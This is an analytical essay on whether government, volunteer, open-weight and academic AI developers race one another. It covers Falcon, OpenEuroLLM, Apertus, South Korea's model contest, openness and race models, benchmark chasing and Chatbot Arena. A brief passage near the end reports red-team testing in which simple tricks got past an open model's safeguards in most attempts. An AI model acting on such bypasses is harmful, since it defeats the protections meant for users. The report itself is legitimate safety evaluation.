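In March 2023 the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute announced Falcon, a language model with 40 billion parameters. The institute called the model proprietary, said it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 and stressed the country's "sovereign capabilities" (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023). In late May it let anyone download the model. Days later it announced that Falcon ranked first in the world on Hugging Face's leaderboard, ahead of a larger model from Meta (Technology Innovation Institute, *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard*, 2023). The leaderboard covered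 only open models, so it did not include OpenAI's.

The first licence charged royalties on commercial use above a certain revenue, according to *Falcon*, a blog post by the software company noze. The institute dropped the royalties on 31 May, two days after announcing its first place. Technology Innovation Institute's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to global demand for access. The royalties might never have earned much, but the institute evidently cared more about gaining users than about collecting royalties.

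The Technology Innovation Institute then released Falcon 180B on 6 September 2023, under its own licence. It announced that training the model had taken four times as much computing as training Meta's Llama 2. Falcon 180B too topped a Hugging Face leaderboard. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), who built the model, placed it among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. Epoch AI's page *Falcon-180B* ranks it sixth of the 23 models the research group tracked at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. That was still a high place for a government institute, six months after it had first announced Falcon.

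Officials openly hoped to win national standing, which a country can want as much as a company wants customers. The institute wrote that Falcon 40B had given the country "a seat at the table" among the most advanced AI nations (Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon 40B*). The research council's director general said the country could now "compete and collaborate with frontline technology nations", according to Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement.

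It is harder to show that the institute hurried. Its engineers began writing their training software in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so Falcon did not begin as a reaction to it. Falcon 180B used more than 15 times as much computing as Falcon 40B, but a developer that simply expected larger models to perform better would have done the same. Almazrouei and colleagues left alignment, the work of making a model behave as people want, to later research. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because their paper was mainly about the earlier stage of training. Falcon is good evidence that a state institute will compete for rank, but it does little to show that the institute will cut corners to do so.

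The institute's later behavior does not fit the idea of a trap well. Falcon 180B has since fallen to 213th of 248 models in Epoch AI's ranking, and the institute did not keep multiplying its spending to win back its place. Falcon 3, in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, in May 2025, had at most 34 billion. In October 2026 the institute released three Arabic models, among them Falcon-Emirati, which Alsuwaidi (2026) presented in *Falcon-Emirati* as a model that learns the local dialect and culture. It has 7 billion parameters, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad. The institute could accept falling behind because it did not depend on selling the best model.

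Abu Dhabi still competes to be first, however, and a developer that cannot lead overall can often lead in a narrower category. In September 2026 another of its institutes, IFM, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reported that IFM had also published the data and methods behind them, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. The models made news as the world's largest "fully open" ones (Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*).

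### Models for languages and public offices

OpenEuroLLM is a project of 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for all the official languages of the European Union. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme. Split equally, the full budget would give each partner less than €2 million.

The project began in February 2025 and scheduled its first models for 31 July 2026 (OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*). After a year it had released models with 2 billion parameters, meant for comparing training data and languages rather than for everyday use. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) promised an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, who coordinates the project, said finding enough computing power for the final models was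 still a significant challenge.

The partners are clearly not racing. They spent much of their first year cataloguing data and making their software run on several supercomputers. If the aim is to give speakers of small languages a model they can inspect and adapt, a year's delay is inconvenient but doesn't defeat that aim.

Other European projects have had similarly modest ambitions. A separate consortium, which includes the University of Edinburgh, built EuroLLM-22B for all 24 official EU languages and compared it with models of similar size. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model for public administrations, small businesses and researchers. According to Slator, a news site for the translation industry, the department adapted Mixtral, an open model that the French company Mistral first released in 2023. Starting from a model that old suggests the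 department was not trying to keep up with the frontier.

Specializing in a language does not protect a project from competition forever, though. If foreign models become better at Maltese than the Maltese model, users may switch to them. The project's supporters would then have to try to catch up or defend the project on grounds of independence or openness.

### Is it only a matter of money?

A sceptic could object that these projects would race if they could afford to. The best test is to compare Falcon with Apertus, a family of open models that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *Apertus*.

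| | Falcon 180B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2023 | September 2025 |
| Parameters | 180 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 3.5 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Most chips used at once | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Computing for the main training | About 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations | About 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations |

Almazrouei and colleagues give Falcon's computing as 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives the total in the table. The Swiss team therefore trained its model with about 1.8 times as much computing as the Abu Dhabi institute, and could have used it to chase a high rank.

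Instead, the team accepted handicaps by training on text in 1,811 languages and setting aside about 40% of the data for languages other than English. It also excluded every page from websites that, by January 2025, had told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, including pages from as early as 2013, before websites made such requests. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The team was partly trying to comply with the EU's AI Act, but a developer interested only in its model's score would have kept as much good text as the law allowed.

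Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that the project's "tight schedule" kept them from experimenting enough with the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. They suspected that they had set it too low. They did not attribute the schedule to a rival. Before the release, they tested the models by hand for dangerous answers, including on chemical and biological weapons, and found nothing that they thought justified a delay. They also claimed that theirs was the largest fully open language model to date.

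The sceptic is partly right. Falcon shows that a state institute with enough money to approach the frontier may well compete for rank. Apertus shows that a public developer with even more computing can use it for other goals. But by 2025 the leading companies used far more computing than either, so the Swiss team had no realistic chance of ranking near the top anyway. We would learn more from a public developer that could afford to reach the frontier and chose not to.

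OpenEuroLLM's experience suggests that money is not the only obstacle. In December 2025 the project received 10 million GPU hours on Europe's supercomputers, according to its Swedish partner AI Sweden. The main training of Apertus 70B took about 6 million. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the chips differ and OpenEuroLLM has to split its hours among several machines and many experiments. Still, a project whose 20 partners must agree on everything would probably be slow even with plenty of money.

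### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's government set up a race among companies. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national model that would perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The science ministry chose five teams and planned to cut the field every six months until two remained (Digital Today). It promised each finalist 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

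In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the Naver Cloud and NC AI teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). It then admitted the start-up Motif Technologies through a playoff, but eliminated it in August, leaving teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the August scoring gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts' opinions and 25 to users' opinions. The users, 49 professionals and 184 members of the public, disagreed most about the four models, and their scores decided the result. Motif scored highest of the four on an international index of model performance, with 47 points. The leading foreign models scored between 61 and 63, and the 95% target would have required more than 57. The ministry eliminated Motif, the team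 closest to its target, because users preferred the other models.

The companies have shareholders, so the contest cannot show how they would behave without a profit motive. But the ministry set the deadlines and the prize. It also made losing damaging, because customers might take elimination as proof of poor technology. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, later admitted that the contest had created a "stigma", but called it unavoidable because the country had to overcome its lack of resources through intense competition. In the terms of the race models, the ministry deliberately raised enmity among the teams.

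Some evidence suggests that the teams responded by building bigger models. SK Telecom's entry grew from 519 billion parameters in the first round to 688 billion in the second. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* that the co-head of LG AI Research said greatly enlarging its model had been a strategic necessity. However, he wanted to catch up with the global leaders and did not mention the other Korean teams, so he might have done the same without a contest. Safety was not scored separately, although LG received credit for its attention to it.

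### From independence to the frontier

By the time of the August cut, the government was losing confidence in its plan. Ryu said that global competition had entered a completely different phase since April, when Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos. In October he announced a second programme, to begin in 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the investment and give the state shares in return for its money, so that the public could benefit from any profits.

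South Korea's change in spending is the best evidence from today's sovereign programmes that a government is racing. The government made the change within months of a rival's release and gave that release as a reason. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, warned that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it "could become far wider than it is today". A government that believes this has much more to lose by being late than one that wants a good Korean chatbot.

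There are reasons for doubt. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that American and Chinese models were already improving quickly when the government designed its first contest, and said the government had lacked a strategy. In his view, it used Mythos as an excuse to abandon a bad plan. The new target is also less ambitious than the word "frontier" suggests, since the ministry wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models.

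The ministry is also changing how the companies it funds compete. Ryu said the ministry had considered whether to give several companies more GPUs or pool everything in one effort, and that the companies themselves thought work at the frontier required something like the new programme. One option is a single jointly owned company. If that happens, the government will have ended a race among Korean developers in order to compete harder with foreign ones. It can end the domestic race because it controls the money, but nobody has similar power over the United States and China.

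The original contest continues with a new emphasis on industrial uses, and its two finalists are due in February 2027. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes a professor who doubts anyone will use the finalists' models if the new programme produces a better one. The ministry planned to invite applications for that programme in December 2026, once parliament had passed the budget, and to choose where to invest around February 2027 (이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Companies outside the current contest can apply too, according to Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*.

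### Paying for science and computing power

The largest Western governments have focused on computing and research rather than a national chatbot. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train models for fields such as energy and materials. In the order, Trump said America was in "a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. In December, the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, less than a tenth of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier programme.

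As Robert Cooper's admission about Japan showed, such language is weak evidence of what officials believe. The order's deadline is more informative, because the department had only 270 days to demonstrate a first working version. But the mission works with companies such as OpenAI and Google rather than competing with them. Its help could speed up the race even if nobody at the laboratories feels rivalry.

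At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for building AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training and running models. The fund is about 535 times OpenEuroLLM's budget. She said she wanted Europe to be one of the leading AI continents.

Europe would need only enough computing power for its own needs to be independent, but a place among the leaders depends on how much everyone else builds. If the United States and China double their capacity, Europe will have to build more to keep its place, whether or not Europeans need the extra capacity.

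## Do volunteer and open-weight projects race, and does openness slow the race?

Governments paid for the Swiss and Abu Dhabi teams' computing. Volunteers and students mostly had to borrow computing power, and for several years they used it to rebuild models that companies had announced but not released.

### A student who held back

In early June 2019, a student in Munich named Connor Leahy said he had rebuilt the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld when it announced the model about 16 weeks earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training it for about a week, with interruptions, on a cluster of Google's AI chips more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He planned to publish his version.

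After talking to OpenAI and to other critics of his plan, he changed his mind. He explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted habits of caution before then. He considered this more important than GPT-2 itself. A developer gains little by delaying a release if someone else publishes a copy, so each copy makes the next delay less likely.

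Leahy therefore did not race as competitors in a multipolar trap are expected to. But he gave up little by withholding his copy, since he had no customers or investors to lose and the copy was worse than the original. In an *Addendum* he wrote that publishing it would have had less impact than publishing OpenAI's own model, though probably still some.

Two master's students at Brown University made the opposite choice that August and released their copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to copy, yet they had copied it with no previous experience of language models. OpenAI did not speed up in response. It published the full model 75 days later and said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August.

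### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access to it without releasing the weights. In July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a chat server for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. The group became EleutherAI, and its volunteers published a large collection of training text at the end of 2020, the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model, but it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

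Leahy had withheld a copy of GPT-2 and was now helping to publish copies of its successor. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI acknowledged the safety objections but was "quite certain" that a release would do more good than harm because it would make more safety research possible. The group was partly right. Researchers at the safety organisation Redwood Research, for example, used its models to study how language models work internally. It is harder to say how much the releases also helped people who only wanted to make models more capable.

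EleutherAI picked its target by looking at a rival, but it shows few other signs of racing. GPT-3 already existed, so OpenAI could not get there first. The volunteers wanted the public to have such a model, and somebody else's would have served that purpose. In the terms of the race models, their enmity was close to zero. Once companies began publishing strong models of their own, the group stopped trying to build the largest one and concentrated on studying how models work. (It could not have afforded to keep up with those companies anyway.)

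BigScience, a year-long research workshop that Hugging Face coordinated, was a much larger effort, with more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers. They trained BLOOM between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, 1 billion more than GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages.

That size looks like an attempt to match GPT-3, but the organisers also had a fixed allowance of roughly a million GPU hours and worked out how large a model they could train with it. Meta gave researchers access to a model of GPT-3's size in May, while BLOOM was still training, and BigScience carried on as planned. It then published BLOOM under a licence that prohibits uses such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Such terms are hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model. They also put some users off,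 so a group that cared only about popularity would have left them out.

### From weeks to days

The table measures each interval from the day the original developer announced its model.

| Original | Copy | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Leahy's unreleased model | About 16 weeks |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 27 weeks |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 42 weeks |
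| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 89 weeks |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 111 weeks |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Stanford's Alpaca | 17 days |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | TinyZero, from Berkeley | 4 days |

The last two intervals are short mainly because the task was easier. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and the weights leaked publicly about a week later. The Stanford team trained the smallest version of LLaMA to follow instructions rather than rebuilding the model. It spent less than $600 and used 52,000 examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model. RedPajama did set out to rebuild LLaMA from scratch, and took 52 days just to release the training data. After R1 came out, the Berkeley researchers reproduced its main training method on a number puzzle, with a small model, for about $30. On the eighth day, Hugging Face announced an attempt to reproduce all of R1.

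Some of these projects were rushed. Stanford took down its public demonstration of Alpaca after about a week because it was expensive to run and its content filters were weak. In February 2025 Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to copy Deep Research, a research assistant that OpenAI had just launched. The deadline had clear publicity value but no obvious technical reason. Still, rushing to make a small copy of an existing system was not going to cause a catastrophe.

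### Why people copy models

Credit is one motive for publishing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom observed that publishing lets researchers show their skill to potential employers, and that the most talented young researchers probably have the most to gain from this.

Many replicators also want access to the models. An EleutherAI member quoted in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* hoped to help academics study these models "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". Others fear concentrated power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the creation of AGI to a few, and Musk gave the same reason for founding OpenAI.

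Of these motives, only credit gives people much reason to hurry, because the first successful copy gets most of the attention. Someone who wants researchers to have access, or power to be spread more widely, should be content whoever makes the copy.

Companies also hire people who have made a name this way, which can leave the nonprofits short of staff. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had about 200 employees in March 2026, according to GeekWire. It is best known for its OLMo language models, which it publishes with their training data and code. Ai2's *Olmo 3* presented the third generation in November 2025, and an improved version followed 22 days later.

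Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that he was joining Microsoft along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two leading researchers. One of the researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi, led OLMo and a $152 million project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Farhadi and the two researchers were to work in Microsoft's superintelligence team.

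The multipolar-trap account predicts that a nonprofit that falls behind will lose staff to those ahead. But Ai2 had not fallen behind by being cautious, and Microsoft may simply have offered better pay and more computing power.

Ai2 kept publishing. On 30 November 2026 it began a week of releases that included training tools and research agents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes one of the agents, which has 4 billion parameters. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many.

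Volunteers and nonprofits no longer build the most capable open models. Every release in Lambert's (2026) timeline of important open-weight models, which runs from February 2023 to August 2026 in *Open Language Models*, came from a company. But open-source researchers may well have invented many of the methods that companies use, as EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told American senators when she argued that the scale of modern models had not made these researchers irrelevant.

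### Companies that give models away

A company can profit from a free model by selling something that goes with it. Bostrom compared this to a software firm giving away its program to sell technical support. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it benefits if good models are cheap and no competitor controls the supply. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, rents out the computers that people need to run large models.

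Moonshot sells access to its own open-weight models. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model went on sale on 23 October, with the weights promised by 4 November. Moonshot therefore had up to 12 days as the only supplier, and it charged double for a faster version. Free weights are also good advertising for Moonshot's paid service when customers are choosing a provider.

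Some companies also give national reasons, though these are easy to give when they also suit the business. Liang Wenfeng wanted China to contribute to AI research. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Altman said he was glad that the world could build on American technology based on democratic values.

These companies compete as hard as any others. The newsletter Interconnects described the market for open models as "brutally competitive", because it has many more suppliers than the market for closed ones and most users choose only a few. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The timing is what we would expect from companies that watch each other closely, though it may be a coincidence. Releasing open weights therefore doesn't show that a developer has left the race, and we can learn little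 from it about how developers behave without a profit motive.

### Two effects of openness

Open releases also affect developers that keep their own models closed. Bostrom argued that they pull in opposite directions.

The first effect of openness is to shrink leads. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of work after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to choose between doing it and staying ahead. The same applies if the safe version is slower or less capable than the unsafe one. The more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without precautions.

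Second, openness makes losing the race less painful. Developers that expect to share in the benefits of AI whoever builds it have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its rival's enmity, and the chance of disaster is one minus that level. Two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2 therefore face a 75% chance of disaster. If openness halves the enmity without changing the lead, the chance falls to 50%. If it halves both, the chance stays at 75%. If it halves the enmity but cuts the lead to a quarter, the chance rises to 87.5%. Openness makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

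Bostrom doubted that openness would slow the race, partly because developers can change their minds. A laboratory could publish its work while AI is still weak and stop when being ahead begins to matter, which would avoid most of the danger from closer competition. But rivals who know that it can stop have no guarantee of sharing in the final prize, so they have little reason to slow down. In January 2016, soon after they cofounded OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

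Bostrom's conclusions were tentative, and he favored some kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good. He also thought outsiders might be better than insiders at noticing dangers, because developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability.

### Can sharing buy restraint?

*IAEA Solution* (2022) gives some formal support to the view that shared knowledge removes the reason to race, but the sharing it models is conditional, unlike open release. A leader gives a laggard some of its technology in return for a promise not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size, which in some conditions means neither too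 small nor too large.

A developer that publishes a model's weights asks for nothing in return. A laggard can use them to catch up, and the developer can no longer offer them in exchange for restraint. Open releases could still reduce enmity by reassuring people that no company will have AI to itself, but they do not produce the agreement on which this model of the race depends.

### How long is the lead?

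If Bostrom was right about shrinking leads, it matters how far behind open developers are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

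The lag has fluctuated rather than shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, it was 71 days when Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute gives a similar estimate of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

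General benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

A developer that needed Bostrom's six months for safety work would therefore probably lose its lead over the best open-weight developers, at least on Raschka's estimate. But it would lose its lead over its closed competitors sooner. In October 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Google tied with one of Anthropic's on another combined index, according to the scores Willison reported. So for any one of these companies, closed competitors are a bigger deterrent to pausing than open-weight models are.

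Open-weight developers would matter more if the closed developers agreed to pause together. On Raschka's estimate, Moonshot might then reach their level in about three months. Catching up could take longer if Moonshot depends on learning from the closed developers' new models. A joint pause longer than that would have to include the open-weight developers too.

The lag also limits how much time a cautious release can gain. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to trusted defenders because it could break into computer systems by itself. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open models had made the dispute over this decision pointless. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities.

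Uren overstated the case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that the defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple tricks in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic has an interest in making a rival look reckless, but one company's caution was still useful for only a few months.

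None of these estimates shows that openness caused the leads to shrink. Moonshot might be just as close to the leading models if nobody had published weights, because it also has its own researchers and can study closed models by using them.

### Did open releases change anyone's plans?

The best-documented case is R1. A week after its release, Altman praised the model and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", an unusually plain admission that a rival's launch had changed a company's timetable. It is less clear what OpenAI brought forward. It released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks.

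Alibaba launched its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January, the first day of the Chinese New Year holiday, when most of its staff would normally have been off work. It compared the model with DeepSeek's. The timing suggests that Alibaba hurried, though the company did not say so.

R1 was strong and cheap as well as open, and a closed model with the same scores and price might have caused as much alarm. But its openness let competitors learn from it and offer it themselves, so they had less time to respond.

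An open release does not always make other developers hurry. OpenAI kept to its schedule for releasing GPT-2 even after students had published a copy. In July 2025, just after Moonshot released a strong open model, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, saying it could not take the weights back once they were out.

Open releases have also reduced some of the profit that developers compete for. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* discussed the fear that free models will turn AI models into a cheap commodity and cut the leading developers' profits. This may do little to slow a race driven by profit, because free models mostly reduce what a company can earn from abilities that others have already matched. Interconnects noted that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that customers still pay for these.

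Openness can therefore hurt the runner-up more than the winner. A company has little to sell if its model is only as good as a free one, but it can still sell a model that is three months ahead. In the race model, enmity rises if only the runner-up loses its profits, so a profit-seeking developer could respond to free competition by speeding up development.

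## Why do academic researchers chase benchmark records?

Students and volunteers could win credit by publishing the first copy of a company's model. Credit matters even more to university researchers, whose careers depend on it. In machine learning, beating a published record is a well-known way to earn it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as labeling thousands of photographs, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks the scores, and the best published score is the state of the art (SOTA). In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2021) described the usual cycle in research on language. One group publishes a set of tasks, argues that it is difficult and reports how well a first model does. Other groups soon beat that score, and often the field then moves on to a new benchmark. Schlangen complained that researchers rarely explain why this counts as progress.

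A record can help a researcher's career. Reviewers tend to like papers that beat the state of the art, universities judge researchers partly by whether leading conferences accept their papers, and a good reputation brings grants, promotion and prizes. Researchers have limited say in which records matter. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) attributes that choice to the field as a whole, through its peer-review norms and how it invests resources. Someone who ignores the fashionable benchmarks may therefore find it harder to publish.

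### Records that teach little

Critics within the field use the term "SOTA-chasing" for publishing record scores that add little of lasting value. A new method may score higher because it is better, or because its inventors spent longer adjusting its settings than those of the older methods they compared it with. When other researchers repeated some of these comparisons more carefully, they found no clear winner. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reviewed 107 surveys of research in areas from computer vision to recommender systems and found surprisingly consistent complaints about evaluation.

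Some critics blame the conferences more than the researchers. In November 2021, the main system for reviewing papers on language processing received about 3,000 submissions. It used software to match papers with reviewers and required authors, including students, to review. A reviewer who knows little about a subject can still see that one number is higher than another, so a record is a safe argument for accepting a paper. Students who need a paper accepted soon have the most reason to use that argument.

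Organisers can weaken this incentive. The Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running American series of tests for search systems, makes participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results explicitly. The organisers want participants to learn which kinds of method work. Some participants still find it hard not to boast.

Chasing benchmark records shows that people compete even without shareholders, but it is only sometimes racing in the sense used here. A researcher who skips a fair comparison to publish before a rival is racing, but the published paper would look the same if they had skipped it out of carelessness because reviewers never ask for it.

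### What influential papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied what researchers present as good about their own work. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each one promoted. For 40% of the papers, two people did the labelling, and they agreed 87% of the time.

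Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 of the 100 papers, and novelty appeared in 77. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any social need the work might meet, and only four made a rigorous case for a link between the work and such a need. Two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of those discussed it.

These figures fit a field that rewards records, but they describe what researchers wrote, not how carefully they worked. Many of the papers may have had no obvious harm to discuss. Academic motives are also hard to separate from commercial ones. By 2018 and 2019, 79% of the papers had ties to companies through their authors or funding, nearly twice the share of a decade earlier, and 81% had ties to universities, so at least 60% had both.

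### Who distorted Chatbot Arena?

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) credits the anonymity with keeping the votes unbiased, but warns that developers may fit their models to the topics and formats popular on the site.

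*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the published score even if none is better than the rest. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high, while the score of a developer that tests only one version will on average not be inflated.

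The largest companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. When they experimentally raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The companies decided how many versions to test and which scores to hide. The organisers allowed this and showed the companies' models to visitors more often. They also removed 205 models from the site but officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues suspected that these problems had built up as the organisers made concessions to large companies. In December 2024, after Singh and colleagues had questioned them, the organisers published a policy that promised to be consistent in how often models appeared. Singh and colleagues reported that the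 disparities continued.

Several of these critics worked for Cohere, a company whose open-weight models competed on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. The critics also submitted private versions to measure the advantage of doing so. Their findings are good evidence that companies exploit a leaderboard, but we can infer little from them about whether academics would do so for credit alone. Developers without shareholders do want high ranks, as Abu Dhabi's advertisements for Falcon showed.

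### Racing to solve proteins

Better evidence about credit comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the pattern of scattered X-rays. Growing better crystals and refining the model take time. The scientist then deposits the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database.

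Researchers who come second can usually still publish, but their work gets less recognition. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, their papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations over five years.

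*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) modelled how this affects how carefully researchers work. Suppose a hurried project achieves 70% of the possible quality and has a 70% chance of finishing first, while a careful one achieves 90% but has only a 40% chance. The winner's credit equals the quality of the work. If second place earns a fifth as much credit as first place for work of the same quality, the hurried project earns an average of 53 points out of 100 and the careful one 47. If second place earns four-fifths as much, the hurried project averages 66 and the careful one 79. The gap in credit between first and second place works much like enmity in the AI race models.

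The model also predicts that scientists will hurry most on the most important proteins, because those attract more rivals. Hill and Stein tested this on 16,215 newly solved structures. The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of expected importance with those at the 10th.

| | How Hill and Stein measured it | Difference for important proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Expected importance | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the protein's type, organism and gene, and how many papers already discussed it | |
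| Competition | Whether a second team had deposited a nearly identical protein before the first team's structure became public | 3.8 percentage points more likely, compared with about 6% for less important proteins |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, compared with about 1.8 years |
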